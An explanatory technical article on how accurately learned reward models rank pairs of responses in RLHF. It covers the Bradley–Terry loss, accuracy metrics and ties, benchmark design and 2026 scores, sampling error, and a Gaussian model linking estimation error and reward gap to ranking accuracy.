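# How accurately learned reward models rank responses, and how estimation error bounds that accuracy

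## What is a reward model, and when is its ranking correct?

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score for how good the response is. The prompt is the text a person gives to a language model, such as a question or an instruction, and the response is the text the language model returns. Developers use the scores to train language models and to pick the best of several responses to the same prompt. Both uses depend on the order of the scores. If the reward model scores a worse response above a better one, training pushes the language model toward the worse response, or the user receives it. A reward model's ranking accuracy is the share of response pairs that it puts in the right order.

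A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and two samples for the same prompt usually differ. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, treat a language model as a map from prompts to probability distributions over responses. They also call the model a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards.

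Reward models are central to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method back to economics, philosophy and optimal control. RLHF usually has three steps. Developers first train a language model, called the policy, to imitate good responses. They then collect human judgments of its responses and fit a reward model to those judgments. Finally, they adjust the policy so that its responses score higher under the reward model, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the policy trained in the first step.

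### Why the data are comparisons

Most people find it easier to say which of two things is better than to score either one, and scores from different people may not be comparable, since one person's seven out of ten may be another's five. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used human judgments to train systems to play Atari games and control simulated robots. They found comparisons easier for people than absolute scores in some domains, and just as useful for learning what people wanted. Their contractors watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one, typically in three to five seconds. The contractors could also call the clips equally good or decline to compare them.

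OpenAI applied the same idea to text in its InstructGPT models, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes. Labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each prompt produced 6 to 36 comparisons. The training set covered about 33,000 prompts. The reward model was a language model with 6 billion parameters. The developers removed its last layer, which turns the network's internal state into probabilities for the next word, and trained it to output a single number instead.

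In a typical reward modeling dataset, each response appears in only one comparison. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts this with a public leaderboard that ranked 130 chatbots from more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per chatbot. One comparison is too few to estimate a separate score for each response, so the reward model has to learn features that many responses share and use them to score responses that no person has compared.

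### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

To get from choices to numbers, developers need an assumption about how people choose. The standard one starts from a true reward r*, a function that gives each response y to a prompt x its real quality as a number. Nobody observes r* directly. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, links it to people's choices:

P(a person prefers y₁ to y₂, given x) = σ(r*(x, y₁) − r*(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

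Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the true reward of y₁ is one unit higher than that of y₂, the probability that a person prefers y₁ is 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73. The probability is 0.5 when the rewards are equal and about 0.88 when the reward of y₁ is two units higher. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other.

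Sun and colleagues give one set of assumptions under which people's choices follow the logistic curve. Each response has a fixed quality, and each annotator adds a personal bias to each response's quality, then picks the response with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, the result is exactly the Bradley–Terry formula. If it follows a normal distribution, the result is the older Thurstone model, whose curve has a similar S shape, so using the logistic curve is partly a matter of convenience.

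Training then amounts to making the recorded choices as probable as possible. Write r̂ for the learned reward model, y_w for the response that the labeler chose and y_l for the other one. The loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small, is for each comparison

−log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l)).

If r̂ scores the first response one unit above the second and the labeler chose the first, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the labeler chose the second, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31. Equal scores would give a loss of 0.69, so the one-unit lead raises the loss more when the labeler disagrees than it lowers it when the labeler agrees.

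This loss is lowest when the difference between two responses' scores matches how often people prefer one to the other. Suppose many people judge the same pair and 73% of them choose the first response. A reward model that scores the two equally has an average loss of 0.69. Scoring the first response one unit higher lowers the loss to 0.58, but scoring it two units higher raises the loss to 0.67, because the loss on the 27% of judgments that favor the second response grows by more than the loss on the other 73% shrinks. The minimum is at about one unit, the difference that the Bradley–Terry model associates with 73%. With enough comparisons, and a network flexible enough to fit them, the learned differences should therefore approach the true ones. Real datasets rarely contain many judgments of the same pair, so in practice the model can learn these differences only from features that responses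 share.

### What comparisons leave open

The formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt changes none of the predicted preferences. The constant can vary from prompt to prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, defines two reward functions as equivalent when their difference depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards imply the same preference probabilities, so they can't be distinguished by comparing responses to the same prompt, however many comparisons are collected. This ambiguity is harmless under the usual RLHF objective, because equivalent rewards lead to the same best policy.

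Models of this kind generally have this problem. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026), a review, notes that the scores have no unique solution until the analyst adds a constraint, such as requiring them to sum to zero. The InstructGPT developers shifted their reward model so that responses written by labelers had a mean score of 0. Shifting the scores by any other constant would have fit the comparisons equally well.

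*ResponseRank* (2025), which proposes a way to learn how strong preferences are, notes that learned scores are comparable only between items that similar training comparisons connect. For example, if labelers compared poems only with poems and code only with code, a score of 4 for a poem and 2 for a piece of code would not show that the poem is better. A neural network will still output a score for each, but the training data do not determine how the two scores relate.

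Under the Bradley–Terry model, comparisons determine the scale of the rewards. Doubling all the rewards would change a preference probability of 0.73 to 0.88, and enough data would reveal the change. Comparisons therefore determine the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, but not the reward of either response.

The reward gap of a pair, written Δ, is the absolute difference in true reward between its two responses. The estimation error of a response is e = r̂ − r*, after removing any constant that all responses to the prompt share. If the constant were not removed, a reward model that added 5 to every true reward would have an error of 5 on every response, even though it predicted every preference correctly.

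A reward model ranks a pair of responses correctly when the learned difference in reward has the same sign as the true difference. The size of the difference doesn't matter. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition.

### Four responses, six pairs

Suppose someone asks why the sky is blue, and a language model produces four responses. Response A explains clearly how air scatters sunlight. B and C are also correct, but B is terse and C rambles. D wrongly says the color is reflected from the sea. The numbers below are invented.

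| Response | True reward r* | Learned score | Learned score minus 3.0 | Error e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 5.5 | 2.5 | +0.5 |
| B | 1.0 | 4.2 | 1.2 | +0.2 |
| C | 0.8 | 4.3 | 1.3 | +0.5 |
| D | −1.0 | 0.8 | −2.2 | −1.2 |

The learned scores exceed the true rewards by 3.0 on average. That is the free constant, and subtracting it leaves the errors in the last column. Four responses make six pairs:

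| Pair | True difference | Learned difference | Right order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.0 | 1.3 | yes |
| A and C | 1.2 | 1.2 | yes |
| A and D | 3.0 | 4.7 | yes |
| B and C | 0.2 | −0.1 | no |
| B and D | 2.0 | 3.4 | yes |
| C and D | 1.8 | 3.5 | yes |

The reward model misranks one pair of the six, so its ranking accuracy on this prompt is 5/6, or 83%.

D has the largest error, contributing 1.44 of the total squared error of 1.98 across the four responses. This error causes no misranking because D is the worst response and the reward model scores it too low. An error of the same size in the other direction would also have caused no misranking, since D would have scored 0.2 on the shifted scale, still well below B and C.

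The reward model misranks B and C, even though its errors on them are only 0.2 and 0.5. Whether it ranks a pair correctly depends on how the difference between its two errors compares with the pair's reward gap. The model overrates C by 0.3 more than it overrates B, but B's true lead is only 0.2, so it ranks C above B. It overrates A and C equally, by 0.5, so those errors cancel and the learned difference between A and C is exactly right.

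Ranking C above B is a small mistake. By the Bradley–Terry formula, B's true lead of 0.2 means that about 55% of people would prefer B to C, and the rest would agree with the reward model. The learned scores imply that about 48% would prefer B. If the reward model had swapped A and D instead, 95% of people would have disagreed with it, but both mistakes add the same amount to the count of misranked pairs.

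### Is there a true reward at all?

The example listed the true rewards. In practice, people supply choices, and we assume that a numerical reward underlies them. Sriraman and Block doubt that this number means anything beyond the ordering it produces when only comparisons are observed.

Sometimes no consistent ordering of the responses exists. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three responses and three equally large groups of people. The first group always prefers response 2 to response 1, the second always prefers 1 to 3, and the third always prefers 3 to 2. Each group is indifferent about the other pairs. A person chosen at random from the three groups therefore prefers 2 to 1, 1 to 3 and 3 to 2, each with probability 2/3. These preferences form a cycle, so no set of scores can match all three.

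*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives the exact condition under which numerical rewards can fit the preference probabilities for a set of responses to one prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log odds of each preference probability p, log(p/(1 − p)), equal the difference between the two responses' rewards. Rewards that fit the probabilities therefore exist exactly when these log odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. If comparisons also link all the responses, the rewards are unique up to an added constant. In the three-group example, each step contributes log 2, about 0.69, so the loop sums to 2.08 and no rewards fit. Human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, also fail the condition, with circular patterns larger than sampling noise would explain.

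So the true reward is at best an approximation for a mixed population of labelers, but it is useful because it measures how far apart two responses are. An ordering alone can't show that B and C were nearly tied while A and D were far apart. A numerical r* gives each pair a gap and each response an error, so we can calculate how large an error has to be to reverse a pair. In some experiments, the true reward is known exactly. For part of their study, Christiano and colleagues replaced the human judges with a program that always chose the clip with the higher score in the underlying game or robotics task.

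## How is ranking accuracy measured when the true reward is unobserved?

Measuring ranking accuracy requires pairs of responses and a way to tell which response in each pair is better. For most prompts nobody knows the true reward r*, so the evaluator must use something observable instead, such as people's choices or an answer key. The measured accuracy depends on that substitute and on which pairs are tested.

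### Pairs, ties and rivals

Razin and colleagues turn the rule of matching signs into a formula for a prompt x and a distribution D over pairs of responses to it. For a random pair y and y′ from D, the accuracy of a reward model r̂ is

acc(r̂) = P[ sign(r̂(x, y) − r̂(x, y′)) = sign(r*(x, y) − r*(x, y′)) ].

The sign function returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative number and 0 for zero. Accuracy over several prompts is the average of the accuracies on each prompt.

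Under this definition, a pair with equal true rewards counts as correct only if the learned scores are also equal. A neural network almost never gives two different responses the same score, so nearly every true tie counts as an error. This matters most when the true reward has only two values, as with a math problem whose answer is right or wrong. Suppose 60% of a policy's answers are right. Two independent answers are then both right or both wrong 52% of the time. A reward model that scores every right answer above every wrong one, but never gives two answers the same score, is only 48% accurate.

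Sriraman and Block count ties as one half instead. They define φ(y, y′) as 1 if y has the higher reward, 0 if y′ does, and ½ if the rewards are equal. The error on a pair is the absolute difference between φ under the learned reward and φ under the true one. It is 1 if the two rewards put the responses in opposite orders and ½ if only one of them has a tie. The reward model in the math example has an error of ½ on 52% of pairs and 0 on the rest, so its accuracy is 74%. Both this figure and the earlier 48% fall short of 100% only because of ties, which is a good reason to test only pairs in which one response is clearly better.

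Ties in the learned scores can also lower measured accuracy. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), a benchmark of reward models, counts a pair as correct only if the preferred response scores strictly higher. The language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was 43.77% accurate when it rated responses one at a time, which is worse than coin flips, and 58.23% accurate when it judged them together as a list. Ties may explain the low figure, since a language model that writes out a rating usually has few values to choose from.

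A stricter measure, defined in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), compares a preferred response with K responses that have lower true reward. A prompt counts as correct only if the reward model scores the preferred response above all K others, and the order of those others doesn't matter. With K = 1 this is ordinary pairwise accuracy, and with K = 3 it is often called best-of-4 accuracy.

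Pairwise accuracy does not determine best-of-4 accuracy, which requires the reward model to score the preferred response above each of the other three. At a pairwise accuracy of 70%, a reward model makes an average of 0.9 errors per prompt across these three comparisons. Its best-of-4 accuracy is 10% if each error falls on a different prompt, and 70% if the errors come in threes on the same prompts. The highest pairwise accuracy that Zhou and Li found was 69.97%, and the same reward model had a best-of-4 accuracy of 49.16%. Three independent comparisons would have given 0.6997³, or 34%. The comparisons aren't independent because they share the preferred response, and if its score is high enough to exceed that of one other response, it will often exceed the rest too.

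Some evaluators report Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings. It is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the number of pairs. Without ties, this means that

τ = acc − (1 − acc) = 2 × acc − 1.

Of the six pairs among the four responses about the blue sky, five were in the right order and one was in the wrong order, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 4/6, or about 0.67. This equals 2 × 5/6 − 1, where 5/6 is the fraction of pairs in the right order.

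| Measure | What counts as correct | Result for random scores |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by matching signs | Same order, or a tie in both rewards | 50%, or less if some true rewards tie |
| Accuracy with ties as one half | Same order, with half credit if only one reward ties | 50% |
| Best-of-(K + 1) accuracy | Preferred response scores above all K rivals | 1/(K + 1), so 25% for K = 3 |
| Kendall's tau | Right pairs minus wrong pairs, as a share of all pairs | 0 |

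The meaning of an accuracy score depends on the chance level. An accuracy of 40% is worse than guessing on pairs, where chance is 50%, but well above guessing when the preferred response is compared with three others, where chance is 25%.

### What can replace the true reward?

When the true reward is unobserved, ranking accuracy is usually measured against preference labels. According to Shang and colleagues, a main reason ranking accuracy became the standard measure is that it requires only a judgment of which response is better, not a numerical reward. Labels can cover any kind of prompt, including requests for advice or poems, and human labels come directly from the people whose preferences the reward model should capture. But the test measures only how often the reward model agrees with the labels. When they disagree, it can't show which is wrong, and a single label doesn't show how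 much better the preferred response is.

Human labels are also noisy. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites an agreement rate of only about 63% between annotators on Anthropic-HH, a public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness judgments. A reward model could therefore disagree with many of these labels and still rank most pairs correctly.

AI labels cost less, but they have systematic errors. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) note in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that a language model acting as a judge tends to favor its own responses, and that its verdict can depend on the order of the two responses. If developers train a reward model on labels from the same judge that later supplies the test labels, the reward model can learn the judge's biases, which raises its measured accuracy.

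A gold reward model is a strong reward model whose scores an experimenter treats as the true reward. The experimenter uses these scores to label training pairs, fits a second reward model to the labels and compares the two models' rankings on new pairs. Because the gold model scores every response, the experimenter can calculate each pair's reward gap and each response's estimation error. Pairs are also easy to generate, and the experimenter can control the exact amount of label noise. Gold reward models are therefore well suited to testing how error affects ranking. They can't show whether people would agree with the ranking, though, because the experiment counts the gold model's mistakes as correct.

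Two reward models can also agree because they share training data. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that the training data for INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B came from the preference dataset used to train Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, another reward model in the study. If one served as the gold model for the other, their agreement would partly reflect the shared data.

For tasks with checkable answers, a program can label responses without relying on anyone's taste. It can compare the final answer to a math problem with an answer key, or run code against unit tests, which check its output on chosen inputs. These labels can still be wrong. Shang and colleagues point out that unit tests are always incomplete, and that math checks sometimes misread the answer and usually ignore the intermediate steps. A solution that reaches the right number through a faulty argument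 can therefore pass. A right-or-wrong check also can't rank two correct solutions, even if one is much clearer. Wang and colleagues note that most open-ended requests have no such check.

### Accuracy on which pairs?

Accuracy is defined over a distribution D of prompts and response pairs, so the same reward model can have different accuracies on different test sets. Wang and colleagues list the scores of many reward models on six test sets. Starling-RM-34B scored 72.0% on RMB, a benchmark with 49 real-world scenarios, but only 60.3% on a set of questions with verifiable answers. Changing the test set can also change which reward model scores higher. Eurus-RM-7b scored lower than Starling-RM-34B on RMB (65.5% versus 72.0%) but higher on RewardBench 2 (58.1% versus 45.5%), which has four responses per prompt.

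The most relevant distribution of prompts and responses depends on how the reward model will be used. Razin and colleagues note that in RLHF, the reward model scores only responses that the current policy produces on the training prompts. A benchmark with other prompts, and with responses from other language models, can therefore give a misleading estimate of accuracy. For best-of-N sampling, which generates N responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, the relevant prompts are those users send later. An evaluator who wants the accuracy for a particular use should sample on-policy response pairs on the relevant prompts and label them, but this requires new labels for every policy. Public benchmarks avoid this relabeling by using the same fixed pairs for every reward model.

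Measured accuracy also depends on the size of the reward gaps, since pairs with large gaps are generally easier to rank. Almost any reward model will have high accuracy on a benchmark that pairs excellent responses with terrible ones.

### How benchmarks build their pairs

The first widely used benchmark, *RewardBench* (2024), pairs each prompt with a chosen and a rejected response, and covers chat, reasoning and safety. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) counts 2,985 prompts in it. Reward models soon did very well on these pairs, with a reported score of 95.0% for INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B. Some training data also overlapped with the test, and the developers of the Skywork preference dataset removed 4,957 training pairs because they resembled RewardBench prompts.

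Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, objected to the common practice in such benchmarks of taking the better response from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model, because a reward model can then rank the pair correctly by recognizing the strong model's style. For most of their own pairs, they used GPT-4o to write both responses. For chat prompts, they had it insert factual errors into a correct response, and human annotators confirmed the errors. For math and code, they sampled many solutions and used answer keys and unit tests to pick a right one and a wrong one.

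One of their examples has three explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The first correctly says that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition. The second replaces "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes it wrong, and the third is a longer version of the second. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave them 4.48, 4.47 and 4.66, so the correct explanation scored barely above the short wrong one and below the long one.

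RM-Bench tests for this bias. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect response, and each response comes in a concise version, a detailed version, and a detailed version with formatting such as headings and bullet points. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect version gives nine pairs per prompt. Easy accuracy covers the three pairs in which the correct response has the more elaborate style, normal accuracy covers the three in which the styles match, and hard accuracy covers the three in which the incorrect response is more elaborate. Random scores would give 50% on all three measures.

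*Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces RM-Bench results in which Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 had an accuracy of 88.9% in the easy setting, 71.9% in the normal setting and 42.1% in the hard setting. The prompts and factual errors were the same in all three, so changing only the combination of styles took the model's accuracy below chance, which its 67.6% average does not show.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, built a harder successor to RewardBench with 1,865 prompts. About 70% of these are real user prompts that earlier benchmarks had not used. In five of its six domains, the reward model has to score one correct response above three incorrect ones, so the chance level is 25%. The method of labeling varies by domain:

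- Factuality: two language models judge each response independently, and the developers keep the label only if both agree.
- Precise instruction following: a program checks whether the response obeys a constraint such as avoiding the letter "u".
- Math: the developers take a majority vote over answers, then check every example by hand.
- Safety: a language model applies written criteria, and people verify every example.
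- Focus: a language model rewrites the prompt slightly, and responses to the altered prompt become the incorrect ones.

The sixth domain, Ties, has questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." Part of its score depends on whether every correct answer beats every incorrect one. The rest depends on whether the margin between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. A reward model that scores "red" far above "green" loses credit even if it ranks both above every wrong answer. Ordinary accuracy ignores the size of these score differences.

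All of these benchmarks are scored as if one response were better for everyone. *UXBench Pro* (2026) criticizes existing benchmarks for measuring mainly correctness or usefulness for training, and revealing little about whether a reward model captures what different users want. Zhou and Li built RMGAP to test part of this. For each of 1,097 tasks, they generated four responses in different styles, such as formal and terse or casual and wordy. They then had a language model write a separate prompt to fit each response. For a task about defining armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another asks for an explanation to give at a safety workshop for teenagers.

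Each response is the preferred one for one prompt and a rival for the other three. A reward model that ignored the prompt, for instance by always favoring formal writing, would get exactly half of the pairs right and choose the best of four exactly a quarter of the time, so style bias alone can't raise its score. The best of the 24 configurations that Zhou and Li tested chose the right response out of four 49.27% of the time. However, language models wrote the prompts and did most of the quality control, with people inspecting a random 20% of the tasks. Some of the errors may therefore be cases where a person would disagree that the intended response fits best.

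Other benchmarks cover particular fields. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) lists separate benchmarks for instruction following, images, document retrieval and AI agents, and concludes that reward model evaluation depends heavily on the task and domain.

### Scores in 2026

In *Skill-RM*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared reward models on RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which focuses on correctness. Their system, Skill-RM, is a language model that follows a written evaluation procedure and can use checklists or run checks before it decides. The table shows some of the results from June 2026, in percent.

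| Reward model or judge | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-RM with Qwen3.5-27B | 85.0 | 91.5 | 82.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B as a plain judge | 81.1 | 89.8 | 80.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.2 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| GPT-4o as a plain judge | 64.9 | 73.1 | 59.8 |

Skill-RM reached 86.0% on RewardBench 2 when it also received evidence specific to each example, such as a reference answer. *Patterning in Practice* reports that Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M scored 96.0% on RM-Bench, higher than any score in the table. Its hard accuracy was 93.5%, about four points below its easy accuracy of 97.6%, so the style bias that Liu and colleagues found in 2024 has nearly disappeared in this model, at least on their pairs.

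A reward model can score high on these benchmarks and still rank other kinds of pairs less accurately. Chen and colleagues also report Kendall's tau on IF-RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model can rank responses by how well they follow instructions. The Skywork model in the second row of the table had a tau of 0.133 and Skill-RM had 0.524, which correspond to accuracies of about 57% and 76% if there were no ties. Scores also vary within RewardBench 2, where Malik and colleagues found that the same Skywork model scored 98.4% on Focus and 66.3% on precise instruction following.

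Scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable across papers. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) omits the Ties domain of RewardBench 2, sets aside 500 other prompts for development, and tests on the remaining 1,263. *RM-OPD* (2026) uses only the 633 prompts on math and safety. Malik and colleagues tried two ways of prompting each language model judge and reported the better result, which slightly favors the judges over reward models that were evaluated only once.

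### Sampling error

A benchmark is a sample of all the pairs that it could have included, so its accuracy figure has a sampling error. For n independent pairs and an accuracy p, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.66 and n = 1,000, the standard error is √(0.2244/1,000), or 1.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval, about two standard errors on each side, runs from 63% to 69%. Halving the standard error would require 4,000 pairs.

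The formula understates the standard error when pairs share prompts and their outcomes are positively correlated. If a math problem is too hard for a reward model, the model will probably misrank several pairs of solutions to it. With m pairs per prompt and an average correlation ρ between their outcomes, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). *RM-OPD* counts 4,761 math pairs in RM-Bench, nine from each of 529 prompts. At an accuracy of 90%, the simple formula gives a standard error of 0.43 points. If ρ were 0.3, the standard error would be 0.80 points, as if the benchmark had about 1,400 independent pairs. If all nine pairs always had the same outcome, it would be 1.3 points. Evaluators who don't know ρ can resample whole prompts with replacement, recalculate the accuracy each time, and use the standard deviation of the results as the standard error.

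RewardBench 2 avoids this problem outside the Ties domain because it combines the three comparisons for each prompt into a single outcome. But its final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so the 102 prompts in Ties count as much as the 495 in Focus. If we treat each domain score as a share of prompts, the 84.1% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B has a standard error of about 1.1 points. A score of 84% calculated over all 1,865 prompts together would have a standard error of 0.8 points.

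Comparing two reward models on the same prompts is more precise than these figures suggest, since prompts on which both succeed or both fail don't affect the difference between them. Skill-RM leads the Skywork model by 0.9 points on RewardBench 2. If exactly one of the two succeeded on 10% of the prompts, and every prompt had equal weight, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.7 points. A 0.9-point lead could then easily be due to chance, unlike Skill-RM's 20-point lead over GPT-4o.

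## How does accuracy change with the gap between two responses?

A single accuracy figure averages over pairs with very different gaps, so it depends on how many close pairs the test set contains as well as on the reward model. Accuracy at gap δ removes this dependence by counting only pairs whose reward gap equals δ:

acc(δ) = P[right order | Δ = δ].

Few pairs have exactly the same gap, so in practice evaluators group pairs with similar gaps. They can also set a gap threshold γ and measure accuracy on all pairs above it:

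acc(Δ ≥ γ) = P[right order | Δ ≥ γ].

With γ = 0, this is ordinary ranking accuracy. Of the six pairs of answers about the blue sky, the only misranked one had a gap of 0.2, and the next smallest gap was 1.0. Any threshold between those values raises the accuracy from 83% to 100% without changing the reward model.

### A Gaussian model

A simple model shows how fast accuracy should rise with the gap. Suppose the true rewards of responses to a prompt are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. (In this section σ is a standard deviation, not the logistic function.) The reward model adds an independent normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation s to each true reward.

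Take two responses with a gap of δ, and let e₁ be the error on the better one and e₂ the error on the other. The better response leads by δ + e₁ − e₂ in learned score. The difference between two independent errors has variance 2s², so its standard deviation is √2·s. The reward model ranks the pair correctly if this difference is greater than −δ, which gives

acc(δ) = Φ(δ/(√2·s)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. With s = 0.5, accuracy is 76% at a gap of 0.5 and 92% at a gap of 1. Only the ratio δ/s matters, so doubling the errors has the same effect as halving the gaps.

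Overall accuracy is the accuracy at each gap, averaged over all gaps. The true difference between two random responses is √2·σU and the difference between their errors is √2·sV, where U and V are independent standard normal variables. If the first response is better, then U > 0, and the reward model ranks the pair correctly when σU + sV > 0, or equivalently V/U > −σ/s.

Now plot (U, V) as a point in the plane. Every direction from the origin is equally likely. The directions with U > 0 run from −90° to 90°, and those that give a correct ranking run from −arctan(σ/s) to 90°. The same argument holds when the second response is better, so

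overall accuracy = 1/2 + arctan(σ/s)/π.

With σ = 1 and s = 0.5, the reward model ranks 85% of pairs correctly. With s = 1, the errors vary as much as the true rewards do, and accuracy falls to 75%.

| Pairs counted | Accuracy with s = 0.5 | Accuracy with s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap of 0.2 | 61% | 56% |
| Gap of 0.5 | 76% | 64% |
| Gap of 1 | 92% | 76% |
| Gap of 2 | 99.8% | 92% |
| All pairs, with σ = 1 | 85% | 75% |

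Most mistakes come from pairs with a small gap. With σ = 1 and s = 0.5, about 28% of pairs have a gap below 0.5, and they account for more than two thirds of the misrankings. Accuracy is 94% for pairs with a gap above 0.5 and 98% for pairs with a gap above 1.

The errors on two responses are often correlated. A reward model that overrates long answers will overrate two long answers by similar amounts, so the errors partly cancel when the scores are compared. If the errors have correlation c, the standard deviation of their difference falls to s√(2(1 − c)). With s = 0.5 and c = 0.5, accuracy at a gap of 0.5 is 84% instead of 76%. If the bias favors only the worse response, accuracy is lower than the formulas give. The formulas describe average behavior under one pattern of errors, while a worst-case guarantee has to hold for every pattern.

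### One reward model, two benchmarks

Suppose two benchmarks use the same four gaps in different proportions:

| Gap | Share of benchmark 1 | Share of benchmark 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 30% |
| 1 | 30% | 20% |
| 2 | 40% | 10% |

The reward model with s = 0.5 scores 89% on benchmark 1 and 76% on benchmark 2. The model with s = 1 scores 78% on benchmark 1. Someone who compared only the 76% and the 78% would prefer the model with twice the error.

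Scores on real benchmarks differ even more. *CAMEL* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B at 95.1% on RewardBench, 73.8% on RM-Bench and 70.2% on JudgeBench. If the Gaussian model held and only the gaps differed, typical gaps on RewardBench would have to be nearly nine times as large as those on JudgeBench. That seems too large a difference, so the reward model probably also makes larger errors on JudgeBench, where it has to judge whether difficult answers are correct.

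### Measurements by strength of preference

Human preference data don't include the true gap between two responses, but annotators can report how strongly they prefer one. For the chat models described in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta had annotators choose the better of two responses and rate it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which included "unsure"). Meta trained one reward model for safety and one for helpfulness. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which each model agreed with the annotators on its own kind of data.

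| Annotators' rating | Safety model | Helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3 | 80.7 |
| Better | 76.3 | 67.5 |
| Slightly better | 65.7 | 60.9 |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 55.3 | 54.7 |
| All pairs | 64.5 | 63.2 |

The safety model agreed with annotators on 94.3% of the pairs with a clear winner but only 64.5% of all pairs, because the test set had so many close pairs. For the overall figure to be that low, at least 56% of the pairs must have had one of the two weakest ratings.

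These figures measure how often reward models agree with annotators' labels. Annotators also agree with each other less on close pairs, so some of the apparent errors on those pairs probably come from wrong labels, and true accuracy may fall less steeply than the figures in the table.

Even when annotators clearly prefer one response, a reward model can be less accurate if it measures a different quality from the one they judged. On helpfulness pairs where annotators rated one response "significantly better", the safety model's ranking matched theirs 64.6% of the time, compared with 80.7% for the helpfulness model.

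How quickly an annotator chooses may also indicate the size of the gap, since people often choose faster when their preference is stronger. *ResponseRank* uses these response times. Because some annotators are generally faster than others, the method can group comparisons by annotator and rank preference strength within each group.

### Measurements with a known true reward

In simulated robotics, a program can calculate the true reward of every state, so researchers can measure how accuracy varies with the true gap in reward. Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding DINO*, trained a reward model on 24 simulated tasks such as opening a door or pressing a button. The model scores the robot's progress from two camera images and a written goal. The researchers rescaled the true rewards within each task and tested only pairs with a gap of at least 0.01. For each task, they used the camera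 setup and wording that worked best, so the results are somewhat favorable.

Accuracy rose above 80% at a gap of 0.06 and stayed there up to a gap of 0.7. It fell at larger gaps, which the Gaussian model does not predict. The drop probably came from how the researchers collected the data. Once the robot had solved a task, it switched to random actions and often undid its work. When an object slips from the gripper, the true reward changes sharply but the images may barely change, so two states with very different rewards can look alike. In the Gaussian model's terms, s was not constant, because the errors were much larger on some of the pairs with the largest gaps.

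The same could happen with text. A single wrong digit can ruin a long calculation, but a reward model that doesn't check the arithmetic could barely distinguish the correct version from the wrong one. A large reward gap makes a pair easy to rank only if the reward model can detect what causes the gap.

As expected, rankings were less accurate when the gaps were small. The researchers found a much lower Kendall's tau for robots that acted at random, whose rewards stayed low and close together, than for robots that followed an expert policy. This matters for training because a new policy starts out acting almost at random.

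### True gap and predicted gap

When a reward model is in use, we know the predicted gap (the difference between the two learned scores) but not the true gap. We can use the predicted gap to judge which rankings to trust, but accuracy at a predicted gap of 1 is not the same as accuracy at a true gap of 1.

In the Gaussian model, suppose the learned scores differ by g. The true lead of the higher-scoring response then follows a normal distribution with mean gσ²/(σ² + s²) and variance 2σ²s²/(σ² + s²). The ranking is correct if this lead is positive. Dividing the mean by the standard deviation gives

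accuracy at predicted gap g = Φ(gσ/(s√(2(σ² + s²)))).

With σ = 1 and s = 0.5, a predicted gap of 1 corresponds to an average true lead of 0.8. Accuracy at that predicted gap is 90%, compared with 92% at a true gap of 1. With s = 1, the average true lead is 0.5, and accuracy is 69% instead of 76%. The predicted gap is larger than the average true lead because the higher score is often partly due to a favorable error.

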